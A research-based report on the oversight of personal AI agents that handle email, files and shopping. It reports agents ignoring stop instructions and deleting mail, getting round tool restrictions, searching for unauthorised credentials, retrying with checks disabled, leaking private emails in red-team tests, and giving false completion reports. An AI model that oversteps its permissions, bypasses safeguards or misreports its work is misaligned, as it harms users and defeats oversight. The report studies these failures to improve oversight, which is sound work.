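Trading limits are fairly easy to define because orders have a price and a size. A spending cap for a personal agent works the same way, but many errands have no such number to limit. For example, an agent writing to a tenant's landlord might threaten that the tenant will move out. A limit on the letter's cost or length wouldn't prevent this, and neither would a rule against contacting new people, since the landlord is already in the tenant's address book.

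At a bank, the person who wants to make a trade usually doesn't set the limit, but banks don't always keep the two roles separate. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed one limit about 985 times, including 31 increases, without the required approval, which they didn't know they needed. Someone using an agent at home has both roles and can raise a limit out of the same impatience it is meant to guard against. They could make changes wait until the next day, but would have to set up that delay beforehand.

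Some trading mistakes are also reversible. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, and Knight could at least sell the shares it didn't want. But if an assistant sends an email by mistake, the user can't require the recipient to forget it.

Speed matters less for some errands than in trading, and just as much for others. A person can stop an agent that writes one letter a day before it writes the next, if they read the first. An agent clearing out a folder may delete thousands of files before its user looks up, and a throttle could save most of them. But a throttle of one message a day would still let the threat in the rent letter through.

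## What has gone wrong when agents handled people's email and files?

When a personal agent fails, outsiders usually have only what the user chooses to post. One of the best-known cases involves OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. It connects a language model to email, files and other services, and users give it instructions by chat, often from a phone.

### Summer Yue's inbox

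On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, wrote on X that her OpenClaw agent had been deleting her email and that she couldn't stop it from her phone. The story spread partly because her field is about getting AI systems to do what people intend.

According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had been using the agent to suggest which messages to archive or delete. This had worked for weeks on what she called her "toy inbox", so she moved on to her real one. She told the agent to "check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete", and added "don't action until I tell you to". Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that the agent was already archiving old mail in other accounts.

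The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described Yue's screenshots. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands to clear the inbox. One command included a note about a "nuclear option" of trashing everything from before 15 February that wasn't on a list of mail to keep. Yue ran to the Mac mini hosting the agent and shut down all its processes.

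Yue said the real inbox was too big. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and every email the agent reads uses up some of it. When the window fills, the agent's software replaces earlier text with a shorter summary, which is known as compaction. Yue said her instruction to wait disappeared during compaction.

If the context window holds 150,000 words and the average email is 300 words long, 500 emails would fill it. A toy inbox with 80 emails would never trigger compaction, so weeks of success there wouldn't show what happens in an inbox with thousands. The agent also had permission to archive mail in the other accounts, and a summary might have combined the two jobs, though this is only a guess.

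The screenshots support Yue's account of the commands and the stop messages, but she is the only source for the weeks of testing and the role of compaction. She wasn't certain of the cause. When another user suggested that the agent's settings might have included an instruction to be proactive, she replied that she had removed every such instruction she could find but might have missed one.

The extent of the damage is also uncertain. Windows Central puts it at hundreds of emails, while Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted" to delete emails. Even with full access to the computer, an investigator might struggle to establish what happened. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) says the central difficulty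 is separating what an agent did from what its user requested, knew or intended.

### Instructions and gates

Yue believed she had set up consent before action, but she had only instructed the model to wait for her consent. An instruction in a conversation is text that influences the model's next step, more or less reliably. A gate is a check outside the model, such as a mail account that rejects any attempt to delete, so it works even if the model loses its instructions.

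OpenClaw's security guide makes the same distinction. It calls written rules for the model "soft guidance only" and leaves enforcement to controls such as tool permissions, approval prompts and sandboxes, which are closed-off areas where commands can do less harm. The owner can set OpenClaw to block all commands on the computer, allow only listed ones or allow everything. In the guide's May 2026 version, OpenClaw ran commands without approval prompts by default for a single trusted user, which the guide describes as intentional.

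Yue's settings aren't public. But her instruction failed and the agent ran its commands without her approval, so any approval gates she had apparently didn't cover those commands.

Her wish would have been easy to enforce, because read-only access would have let the agent list emails to delete without being able to delete them. Other wishes are harder to turn into permissions. An agent needs the same permission to send the landlord a polite letter as a threatening one, so a person or a program has to read the letter before it is sent.

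After the deletions, the agent told Yue that it had saved a "hard rule" to show her a plan and get her approval before acting. Tom's Hardware explains that the file containing the rule survives compaction, so the rule is harder to lose, but it is still an instruction that the agent could fail to follow.

A case at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, suggests why this may not be enough. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), from the English accountancy body ICAEW, reports that a coding agent deleted the company's data in nine seconds while the founder watched, unable to stop it. Asked why, the agent quoted a standing rule against running destructive commands unless the user requested them. The quoted part of the rule concerned git, a tool for tracking versions of code, so it may not have covered the deletion. An agent's explanation of its own mistake is also weak evidence of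 the cause.

### Stopping an agent by asking it

A stop message can fail for the same reason as an instruction to wait. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, a message that arrives while the agent is working normally goes to the model at its next step. The model then processes it along with everything else in its context. The user is therefore relying on the model to follow the stop message just after it failed to follow an earlier instruction.

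OpenClaw's software ends a run when the user sends certain exact phrases. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told Yue a plain "stop" was one of them, but she had written longer messages. Version 2026.2.24, released within days of her post, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). By October the list also included "stop don't do anything", so all three of her commands should now work.

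"Stop deleting my email" still isn't on the list, and few people will remember the listed phrases while their inbox is emptying. According to the documentation, users should ask the agent to end some background processes, which again relies on the agent.

Shutting down the program worked because it didn't depend on the model, but Yue had to reach the computer first. Someone who supervises an agent by phone needs a way to stop it from there, such as withdrawing its access to the mail account. Yue also used her first message to ask what was going on, much as Knight Capital's technicians looked for the fault while their software kept trading.

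### What 290 reports of damaged files have in common

Yue's explanation fits a known pattern. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most involved coding agents. The researchers found 205 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, and the rest on social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

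Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing any damage. The researchers worked through 100 reports by hand to define their categories, had an AI agent label all of the reports, and then reviewed its labels. They could assign several causes to one report.

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The model chose an action the user didn't want | 130 |
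| The model didn't follow an explicit instruction | 56 |
| The model followed instructions planted by an attacker | 21 |
| A safeguard around the model failed | 147 |
| Fixed permissions were too loose or too strict | 130 |
| The user had approved actions in advance | 80 |
| The approval prompt didn't show what the action would do | 31 |

Of the 56 reports of unfollowed instructions, 38 involved a model ignoring an instruction and 28 involved an instruction lost in compaction; some involved both. Larger context windows might prevent some of the losses, but they would do little to stop a model from ignoring instructions that are still in its context.

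The last two rows cover 105 reports in which the user's review, or the lack of it, played a part. In some of the 80 cases of advance approval, users had switched on what programmers call "YOLO mode", which lets the agent do anything without asking, to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. One user turned off protection against deletion so that an agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

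In the 31 cases with uninformative prompts, the user may have been asked to approve the action and still had little chance of spotting the problem before approving it. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" doesn't show what the script will do.

Some of the users in the other 80 cases would probably have approved the harmful action even if they had been prompted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people accept 93% of the prompts from one popular coding agent.

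Agents can also bypass gates. In 77 reports, agents could get around a restriction on one tool by using another. If the software blocked its built-in delete function, for instance, the agent could still delete files with the command "rm". In 52 reports, a filter checked the wording of commands but missed their effects. Zhong and colleagues therefore argue for putting the rules on the files themselves, where they apply however the agent tries to reach them. Read-only access to a mailbox works the same way.

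### Doing more than the user asked

The models' most common fault was choosing the wrong action. In 50 reports, the agent had roughly the right task but went too far. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code. Another agent, asked to find a file in a project, searched the user's entire home directory.

Anthropic keeps an internal log of similar behaviour by its own agents and has published examples adapted from it to show what an automated approval system should block.

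| Situation | What the agent did | Why the user might object |
|---|---|---|
| A user asked it to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program) | Tried to delete branches from the shared server | The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine |
| A user said "cancel my job" | Picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it | It may have been someone else's |
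| A login failed partway through a task | Searched settings files for other credentials | Nobody had given it those credentials for this task |
| It wanted to share a script to find a fault | Prepared to post it on an outside website | The script may have been confidential |
| A check blocked the release of some software | Tried again with the check turned off | The release could have affected systems that others used |

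Anthropic calls much of this behaviour "overeager" because the agent takes steps the user never authorised while trying to finish the job. In the first two examples, the request was vague and the agent guessed what the user meant. In the last three, the agent met an obstacle or saw a shortcut and acted without asking.

The same thing could easily happen at home. Someone who tells an agent to "clear out the old photos" may mean only the ones on their phone, but the agent also has access to an album shared with the family. ICAEW describes a photographer in Greece who asked an agent to sort files and lost everything on a drive.

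An agent may also interpret "old" sensibly a hundred times and then apply it to the wrong folder. The economic models of delegation leave out rare, large mistakes like this.

### Agents with their own email accounts

Most of these reports concern files and code. For email, *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a more deliberate test. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make OpenClaw agents misbehave. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 and had working email accounts, chat access and control of their own virtual computers. Each agent had an owner, but other people could write to it too.

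In one case, a researcher gave an agent she didn't own a fictional password to keep secret, then asked it to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it suggested resetting its entire mail setup. It asked her to confirm, checked again and went ahead. The reset cut off the agent's access to its mail, and its owner had to set up that access again. The agent reported that the secret had been deleted, but the email was still on the mail provider's server.

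The agent asked for consent before acting, but it asked someone other than the owner. A confirmation prompt doesn't protect the owner if someone else can answer it.

In another case, a researcher claimed to be short of time and asked for a list of recent emails. The agent gave him the sender and subject of 124 messages, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for their contents, it gave him the text of nine emails unrelated to him.

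A third test used a mailbox with invented personal details. The agent refused when asked directly for a Social Security number contained in an email, but it disclosed the number, along with bank and medical details, when asked to forward the whole email. A rule such as "never reveal my Social Security number" may therefore work only when someone asks for the number directly.

The agents didn't always give in. One refused to help fake the sender of an email. Another refused to arrange a meeting with its owner, but revealed the owner's private email address in the process.

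Shapira and colleagues gave their agents very broad powers, including unrestricted use of commands, and OpenClaw was at an early stage. Newer models may also resist these tricks better. The tests show that an agent can disclose private mail to a stranger who asks the right way. They provide less evidence on a more ordinary mistake, like the threat in the rent letter, where an agent sends the intended recipient the wrong message without anyone trying to trick it.

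### What the user can undo

How much a lost veto matters depends partly on what the user can do afterwards.

| What the agent did | What the user can do |
|---|---|
| Moved an email to the trash | Restore it before the mail service empties the trash |
| Deleted or overwrote a file | Recover it from a backup or saved version, if there is one |
| Revealed a password | Change it, though someone may already have used it |
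| Sent a message | Write again to correct or retract it |
| Revealed a medical condition | Ask the recipient to keep it private |

The commands in Yue's screenshots were for trashing mail, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so she may have been able to recover many of them. The disclosures in Shapira and colleagues' study looked much less dramatic, but if the details had been real, the owner could not have made them private again.

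Files fall somewhere in between. Of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user could recover from the harm, 31% were easy to fix and 29% took substantial effort. In the other 40%, the user permanently lost something, such as personal documents without a backup or recent work they hadn't saved elsewhere.

Even a reversible action can have permanent effects if nobody notices it in time. If an agent puts a job offer in the trash, the user can restore the email a week later, but the deadline for accepting may have passed.

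Software can make some actions easier to undo. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. The system can't undo an agent reading a secret, so it asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

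For email, the nearest equivalent is the drafts folder, but an agent that can only save drafts is limited to giving advice. Some mail services also hold each outgoing message for a few seconds so the sender can cancel it. That delay helps a person who notices a typo just after pressing "send", but it does little for someone whose agent sends mail while they sleep.

### Why incident reports can't give rates

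None of this shows how often agents go wrong, because public reports don't include the total number of tasks that agents carried out, including the uneventful ones. Zhong and colleagues' collection has 97 reports about Claude Code and 32 about Google's Gemini agent. But if people used Claude Code for ten times as many tasks, Gemini would have more reports per task.

Reports also depend on someone noticing the problem. Where the researchers could tell, 83% of users had noticed the harm immediately and 8% never had. The cases in that 8% came from security researchers, so the true share of unnoticed harm could be much larger.

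Publicity also distorts the count. Yue's loss of her emails made international news because of her job, while a shopkeeper's loss of as many emails might have gone unreported. The AI Incident Database's entry on her case relies on a single news article about her own posts. The OECD's entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, comes from a monitor that gathers news stories automatically and uses AI to describe them. Adding up the entries in both databases would count her case twice.

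*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examined more than 25,000 Reddit posts from OpenClaw communities and kept 162, about 0.6%, that were relevant to security. Even with this many posts, the percentage doesn't measure how often security problems occur, because one post may describe a month of trouble-free use and another a single bad afternoon.

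## Can people see what an agent did on the way to its result?

Summer Yue could watch her agent clearing out her inbox, so she knew that something was wrong. Many of an agent's choices are harder to see. Suppose the tenant asks an agent to find out what similar flats cost and add the figure to her letter. The agent might take twenty steps, including searching two property sites and skipping a third that requires a login. It might also decide that "similar" means two bedrooms within a mile, guess the size of a flat whose listing doesn't give one, and leave out a cheap flat as a likely scam. The tenant sees only the sentence "Comparable flats cost 8% less." Other defensible choices might have given a figure of 3% or 15%.

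If an assistant only suggests that she mention the broken heating, she can judge that advice in full before anything happens, because she knows whether the heating broke. She can't judge the 8% that way. By the time she reads it, the assistant may also have taken steps with effects of their own, such as giving her phone number to a letting agency to see its prices. Spot checks can easily miss an error. If one of the twenty steps is wrong and she checks five at random, she has a one in four chance of finding it.

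Advice can also have hidden steps, since an agent may open dozens of pages to answer a question. Much of the evidence on this subject comes from agents that only answered questions. Users can still check such an answer before acting on it, if they realise it needs checking.

### Checking an agent's work afterwards

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent works in a web browser. Users can edit the agent's plan, take over the browser, and approve or refuse irreversible actions. They can also see a trace that lists the planned steps and describes each action, with summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had used agents before.

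In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The counts below leave out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to the cart | 1 of 9 |
| Find all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site and list them alphabetically | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family of four would save with annual aquarium passes over four visits | 10 of 12 |

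These are failures of the person and the agent together, since participants could step in at any point. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay different prices at the aquarium. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues didn't count this assumption as an error, so their count of ten wrong answers is lenient. For a nearby children's museum, the agent consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington. The museum listed all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's site made visitors tick a box to claim residency, so the agent seems to have taken whichever path needed fewer clicks.

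Not everyone minded the errors. One participant got five of the six tuna recipes and called that "probably good enough".

The second study tested whether a better summary would help. Participants used one of three designs to judge whether the agent's answers on finished tasks were correct. They always had access to the full trace as well.

| Design | What it shows | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on all answers | Average time |
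|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main steps, in order | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short written justification, linked to screenshots | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

Each design had its own three tasks, so the Specification may have done better partly because its tasks were easier. The answers came from GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

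In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist and assumptions directly to the trace and compared this display with the ordinary one. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5, four with each display. Half of the answers were wrong.

With the new display, people who correctly rejected an answer took about 230 seconds, compared with 271 with the ordinary trace. Overall accuracy barely changed, rising from 73% to 77%. But when people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had rejected when using the ordinary trace.

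With so few participants, the time saving could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence is only just distinguishable from chance. The new display could plausibly have raised confidence by presenting some of the agent's mistakes in a more convincing form. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's own trace, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the item got a green tick.

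### Why a sensible process persuades people

In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". It makes sense to consider the process, because an absurd one is a good reason to doubt the answer. But a sensible process is only weak evidence that the answer is right, because an agent can have a good plan and still get one step wrong.

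Suppose 60% of an agent's answers are right, and the process looks sensible behind 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Seeing a sensible process should then raise the user's confidence from 60% to only 64%. Seeing an absurd one should lower it to 27%. (The figures are invented, but the gap will be like this whenever most wrong answers come from sensible-looking work.)

Participants also asked themselves whether the agent had done what they would have done. This comparison catches a strange method, but not an oversight that the person shares with the agent. They tended to check the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. In the aquarium task, the sums could be correct even though one of the prices was a guess.

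A trace lists only what the agent did, so it doesn't show websites the agent never opened. Several participants wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find, or which other sources it could have used. One said of the agent's search, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." Participants liked lists of assumptions, which help with part of this problem, but such a list can include only the choices that its writer recognised as assumptions.

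### Watching the agent while it works

Since traces are hard to review afterwards, a user might watch the agent while it works instead. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 16 mock websites, each containing one "dark pattern". Dark patterns are designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a data-sharing consent box that is already ticked.

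Six agents first used the sites alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, running in a general-purpose browser tool, each fell for six of the 16 designs. OpenAI's Operator, a purpose-built browser agent, fell for none, avoiding 11 and stopping to ask the user about the other five.

Agents sometimes detected a problem and continued anyway. On one site that slipped an extra item into the shopping cart, Claude 3.7 noted the duplicate but still went to checkout. Of the people who later did this task themselves, 70% avoided the trap.

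In the second part, 22 people did eight tasks by themselves and supervised Operator on the other eight by watching recordings. They let the video play if they approved and skipped the rest if they didn't. The table gives the share who avoided the dark pattern on the five sites where Operator, working alone, had stopped to ask.

| Dark pattern | People alone | People supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
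| Harmful settings chosen in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded choices | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Tang and colleagues write that supervision improved avoidance in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows an improvement in ten, a tie at 100% in four and a worse result in two. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person can account for a difference of nine percentage points.

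It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from supervision. Operator had avoided the other 11 designs without help, so people watching it could do well on those by leaving it alone. In the five cases where it had left the decision to the user, between a quarter and four fifths of supervisors avoided the trap, some only by abandoning the task when the agent did something unexpected.

People noticed less when they supervised the agent. They said they had noticed nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did themselves. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked and missed the rest of the page. One accepted its choice of bin bags, then went back to the site and realised the bags might be too small. Thirteen of the 22 said they had to guess why the agent did things, for example by assuming it had picked the cheapest item.

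Participants were happy for an agent to fill in forms or search through settings, but were annoyed when it chose among several suitable products without asking. One wanted it to "tell me what are the top 3 choices" and let the user decide. The agents in this study date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may be harder to fool, but they could still choose the wrong bin bags if they have no information about the size of the user's bin.

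### When the final report doesn't match the work

Outside experiments, many people will read only the agent's closing message, which is its own account of its work. They won't watch the agent or read its trace. The best evidence on these messages comes from coding agents, because their software logs every action and researchers can compare the log with the message.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 real coding sessions and found that the final report referred to about one action in eleven on average. Leaving actions out can be reasonable, since the typical session had 59, more than most users would want to read about. The larger problem was that the more an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. A user who compares the approved plan with the report may therefore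 find that they match, even though the agent did something else.

In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't estimate how common such claims are, because their automated check agreed poorly with their own reading of the logs.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, manually checked 435 reports from the same public collection of sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. An unsupported claim may still be true. In a separate set of cases, where a user had challenged a claim and the agent had backed down, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and about 13 minutes of the agent's time.

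Agents can misreport what they did, and better models don't seem to have solved this. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review every file in a folder. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80% of those incomplete reviews, it either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. The more capable models in the Claude and GPT families were no more open about incomplete work than the weaker ones. The five test scenarios were deliberately demanding, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary errands, but an agent could easily make the same kind of false claim there, such as saying it compared prices on all the main sites when it had skipped some.

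Users seem to have more reason to believe an agent when it admits failure than when it claims success, though the evidence comes from a small number of reports. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on building other agents, found nine final reports that conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the records.

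### Would people notice a worse deal?

When an agent shops for someone, the user may see only the purchase. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which customers' agents searched for restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid. The customers' agents accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever accepted the third.

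When some offers are better than others, a customer whose agent takes the first one can lose money without seeing it. The simulation measured the customer's gain as twice the average price of a suitable order, minus what the customer paid. For a meal that costs $12 on average, accepting a $14 offer leaves the customer $10 better off, while a $9 offer leaves them $15 better off. The customer gets the dish they asked for in both cases, so one who pays $14 may never learn that the $9 offer existed.

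Customers gained less when their agents had more options. Raising the number of search results from three to one hundred cut customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may search more thoroughly.

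An agent's preferences can also change without its user doing anything. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that shopping agents favoured products in certain positions on the page. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top one.

These customers were simulated, so they could not say whether they had noticed. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment with real people and belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then traded for them without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

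The company also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price in the market was $12. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38 in one version, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65 in another.

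People rated the two models' deals as equally fair, with averages of 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale where the midpoint meant a fair deal. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage, but the evidence is suggestive at best. A split of 17 to 11 could be chance, or it could reflect a real preference that 28 people are too few to confirm. Some participants may have noticed the lower price and not cared, for example because they mainly wanted the bike out of the house. They were also volunteers trading with colleagues, using a $100 budget from their employer. On the other hand, they saw the results of all four markets before answering the survey, whereas a seller in an ordinary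 market would see only the $38.

### When checking the result is enough

Vanguard's clients saved hours by no longer watching how the software invested, and for many errands users only need to check the result. That is enough if the user can recognise a good result, if the result includes everything the agent changed, and if she can still correct it. A cropped photo meets all three conditions, and so does a dentist's appointment in a calendar. In Anthropic's experiment, one agent bought its user the same snowboard he already owned, and he could see the mistake without a record of the agent's steps.

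Other results look just as good when something has gone wrong.

| What the user asked for | What the result shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| The cheapest hotel near the station | A room and its price | Cheaper rooms that the agent never looked at |
| All the tuna appetizers on a site | A tidy list | The recipes missing from it |
| The savings from an annual pass | An amount in dollars | The price that the agent guessed |
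| A subscription to a video channel | A working subscription | Consent to personalised advertising |

The case in the last row occurred in Tang and colleagues' tests. An agent running on GPT-4o misread a confusing checkbox as a requirement for subscribing and agreed to share the user's data. Tang and colleagues call this "unsafe success", because anyone who measures only task completion will count it as a success. An agent can also take steps that the user would permit individually but that together produce a result she would forbid.

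In these cases the user may not need the whole trace. For the hotel, she could compare a few prices on another booking site, which takes a couple of minutes and doesn't rely on the agent's account of its search. She doesn't need to do this every time. A buyer who overpays by $2.45 on each of fifty purchases loses more than $120. She couldn't tell from any single receipt, but she might find out by checking a handful of them against other sellers' prices.

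## Do people stop checking once an agent usually gets things right?

Comparing a few of an agent's purchases with other sellers' prices works only if the buyer keeps doing it, and after fifty good purchases she has less reason to. Checking less is partly sensible. In the earlier example, where one action in 100 was bad, a 30-cent check was worthwhile only for actions that could cost her more than $60. If only one in 1,000 is bad, the threshold rises to $600, and she can leave most errands unchecked.

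But she doesn't know how often the agent goes wrong. An agent that makes a mistake in 3% of its errands still has about a 5% chance of completing 100 in a row without one. If she notices only half of the mistakes, an agent that errs in 6% of its errands has the same chance of seeming to make none. Once she stops checking, she won't see any mistakes, however many the agent makes.

### Losing attention and losing skill

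According to Mitchell and colleagues, the worry that people will gradually stop checking goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more of a job a machine does, the less its operator practises the job or follows what is happening, so the operator is least prepared in the rare cases when the machine needs help.

People can lose attention and skill separately. A retired accountant who lets an agent file her tax return unread could still find a mistake if she looked. Someone who no longer understands his return will probably miss mistakes even if he reads every line.

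Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* tested 30 people on a simulated control task, automating different parts of it and letting the automation fail several times. While the automation worked, people did best when it carried out the actions. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Automating the choice of action was associated with a lower workload and better situation awareness, or grasp of what was going on.

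That result suggests that the trouble starts when a machine acts, but a later meta-analysis of 18 experiments, most of them with students, concludes that it is most likely to start earlier, when the machine begins choosing what to do. The meta-analysis ranked the systems in each experiment by how much they automated and correlated that ranking with performance, on a scale from −1 to +1. More automation went with better performance while the system worked (+0.51) and worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). Both correlations were stronger (+0.68 and −0.90) in six experiments that compared systems that only analysed information with systems that also chose an action or carried it out.

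If so, an assistant that only recommends a letter already causes some of the harm that this reference has linked to sending it. But the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. The values from two of the six experiments, −0.82 and −1, average almost exactly −0.90, so it seems that only those two measured how people coped after a breakdown. The correlations also measure how consistently the results pointed one way, not how large the effects were. And in one of the two experiments, people coped worse only when the machine carried out the actions.

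### Advice, action and a wrong diagnosis

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report that experiment as the first of two in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. It comes close to a direct test of whether an aid that acts is worse than one that advises. They trained 56 engineering students to look after the simulated life-support system of a space capsule, in which valves leaked and sensors broke. A quarter of the students worked by hand for all five 40-minute blocks. The others had one of three aids during the middle three blocks.

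All three aids diagnosed the fault. The first stopped there, the second also listed the steps needed to deal with it, and the third carried out those steps if the student confirmed. Each aid was right about 18 faults in a row and then wrong about the next. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could be wrong and told them to check its diagnosis.

| What the aid did | Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis | Control of the system by hand afterwards |
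|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed the fault | 6 of 14 | Better than at the start |
| Also recommended what to do | 7 of 14 | Better than at the start |
| Also did it, once the student confirmed | 5 of 14 | Slightly worse than at the start |

Of the 14 students with no aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. So having a diagnosis to accept made students much more likely to misdiagnose it, but whether the aid went on to act made no clear difference. With 14 students in each group, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

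By contrast, students lost manual skill only with the aid that acted for them. The loss was small and affected how well they kept the oxygen level steady, not how well they diagnosed faults. Manzey and colleagues point out that the experiment compressed into hours a process that would normally take months or years, so it may understate the loss.

Students also accepted diagnoses faster from the aid that acted, after about 21 seconds compared with 28 for the other two, although all three aids gave the same diagnoses. With the most complicated faults, students using this aid were more likely to skip the last part of the check, which was to try something out on the system.

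Manzey and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments in which mistaken aids did more harm when they recommended actions than when they only gave information. In one, by Sarter and Schroeder, pilots dealt with ice on the aircraft using an aid that either only identified where the ice was or also recommended a response. Wrong information hurt both groups, but it hurt the pilots who got recommendations more. Rovira and others found much the same in simulated military decisions.

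On this evidence, people already miss mistakes when an assistant only gives advice, and letting it act for them adds little to the problem. That counts against part of this reference's premise, since a tenant may accept a bad letter just as readily when she has to send it herself. When the assistant acts, people do lose some practice at the task and are tempted to skip laborious checks. They also lose the chance to catch a mistake between the advice and the act, an effect none of these experiments measured.

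None of the three aids could act without the student's approval, either. In essentially the same simulation, Lorenz and others had earlier tested an aid that acted unless the user vetoed it. Its users spent more time checking than those who got only recommendations, and coped better after it broke down. But the aid always waited a fixed time for a veto, so its users gained nothing by hurrying. Manzey and colleagues think that this and the effects of practice make the result hard to interpret.

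### Looking without seeing

People can check the evidence and still accept a wrong answer, although the word "complacency" suggests that they don't bother to check. Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They spent no longer on those readings than they had when the aid was right, while the students who caught the mistake slowed down.

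In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation at that moment and asked students what they had just seen. Of the 11 who accepted a wrong diagnosis this time, six hadn't checked everything. The other five had, but four of them couldn't correctly report the readings. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the flow on the screen was much lower.

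A log of what a user opened is therefore poor evidence that she checked it. The tenant may scroll through the whole letter and still remember it as polite when it wasn't.

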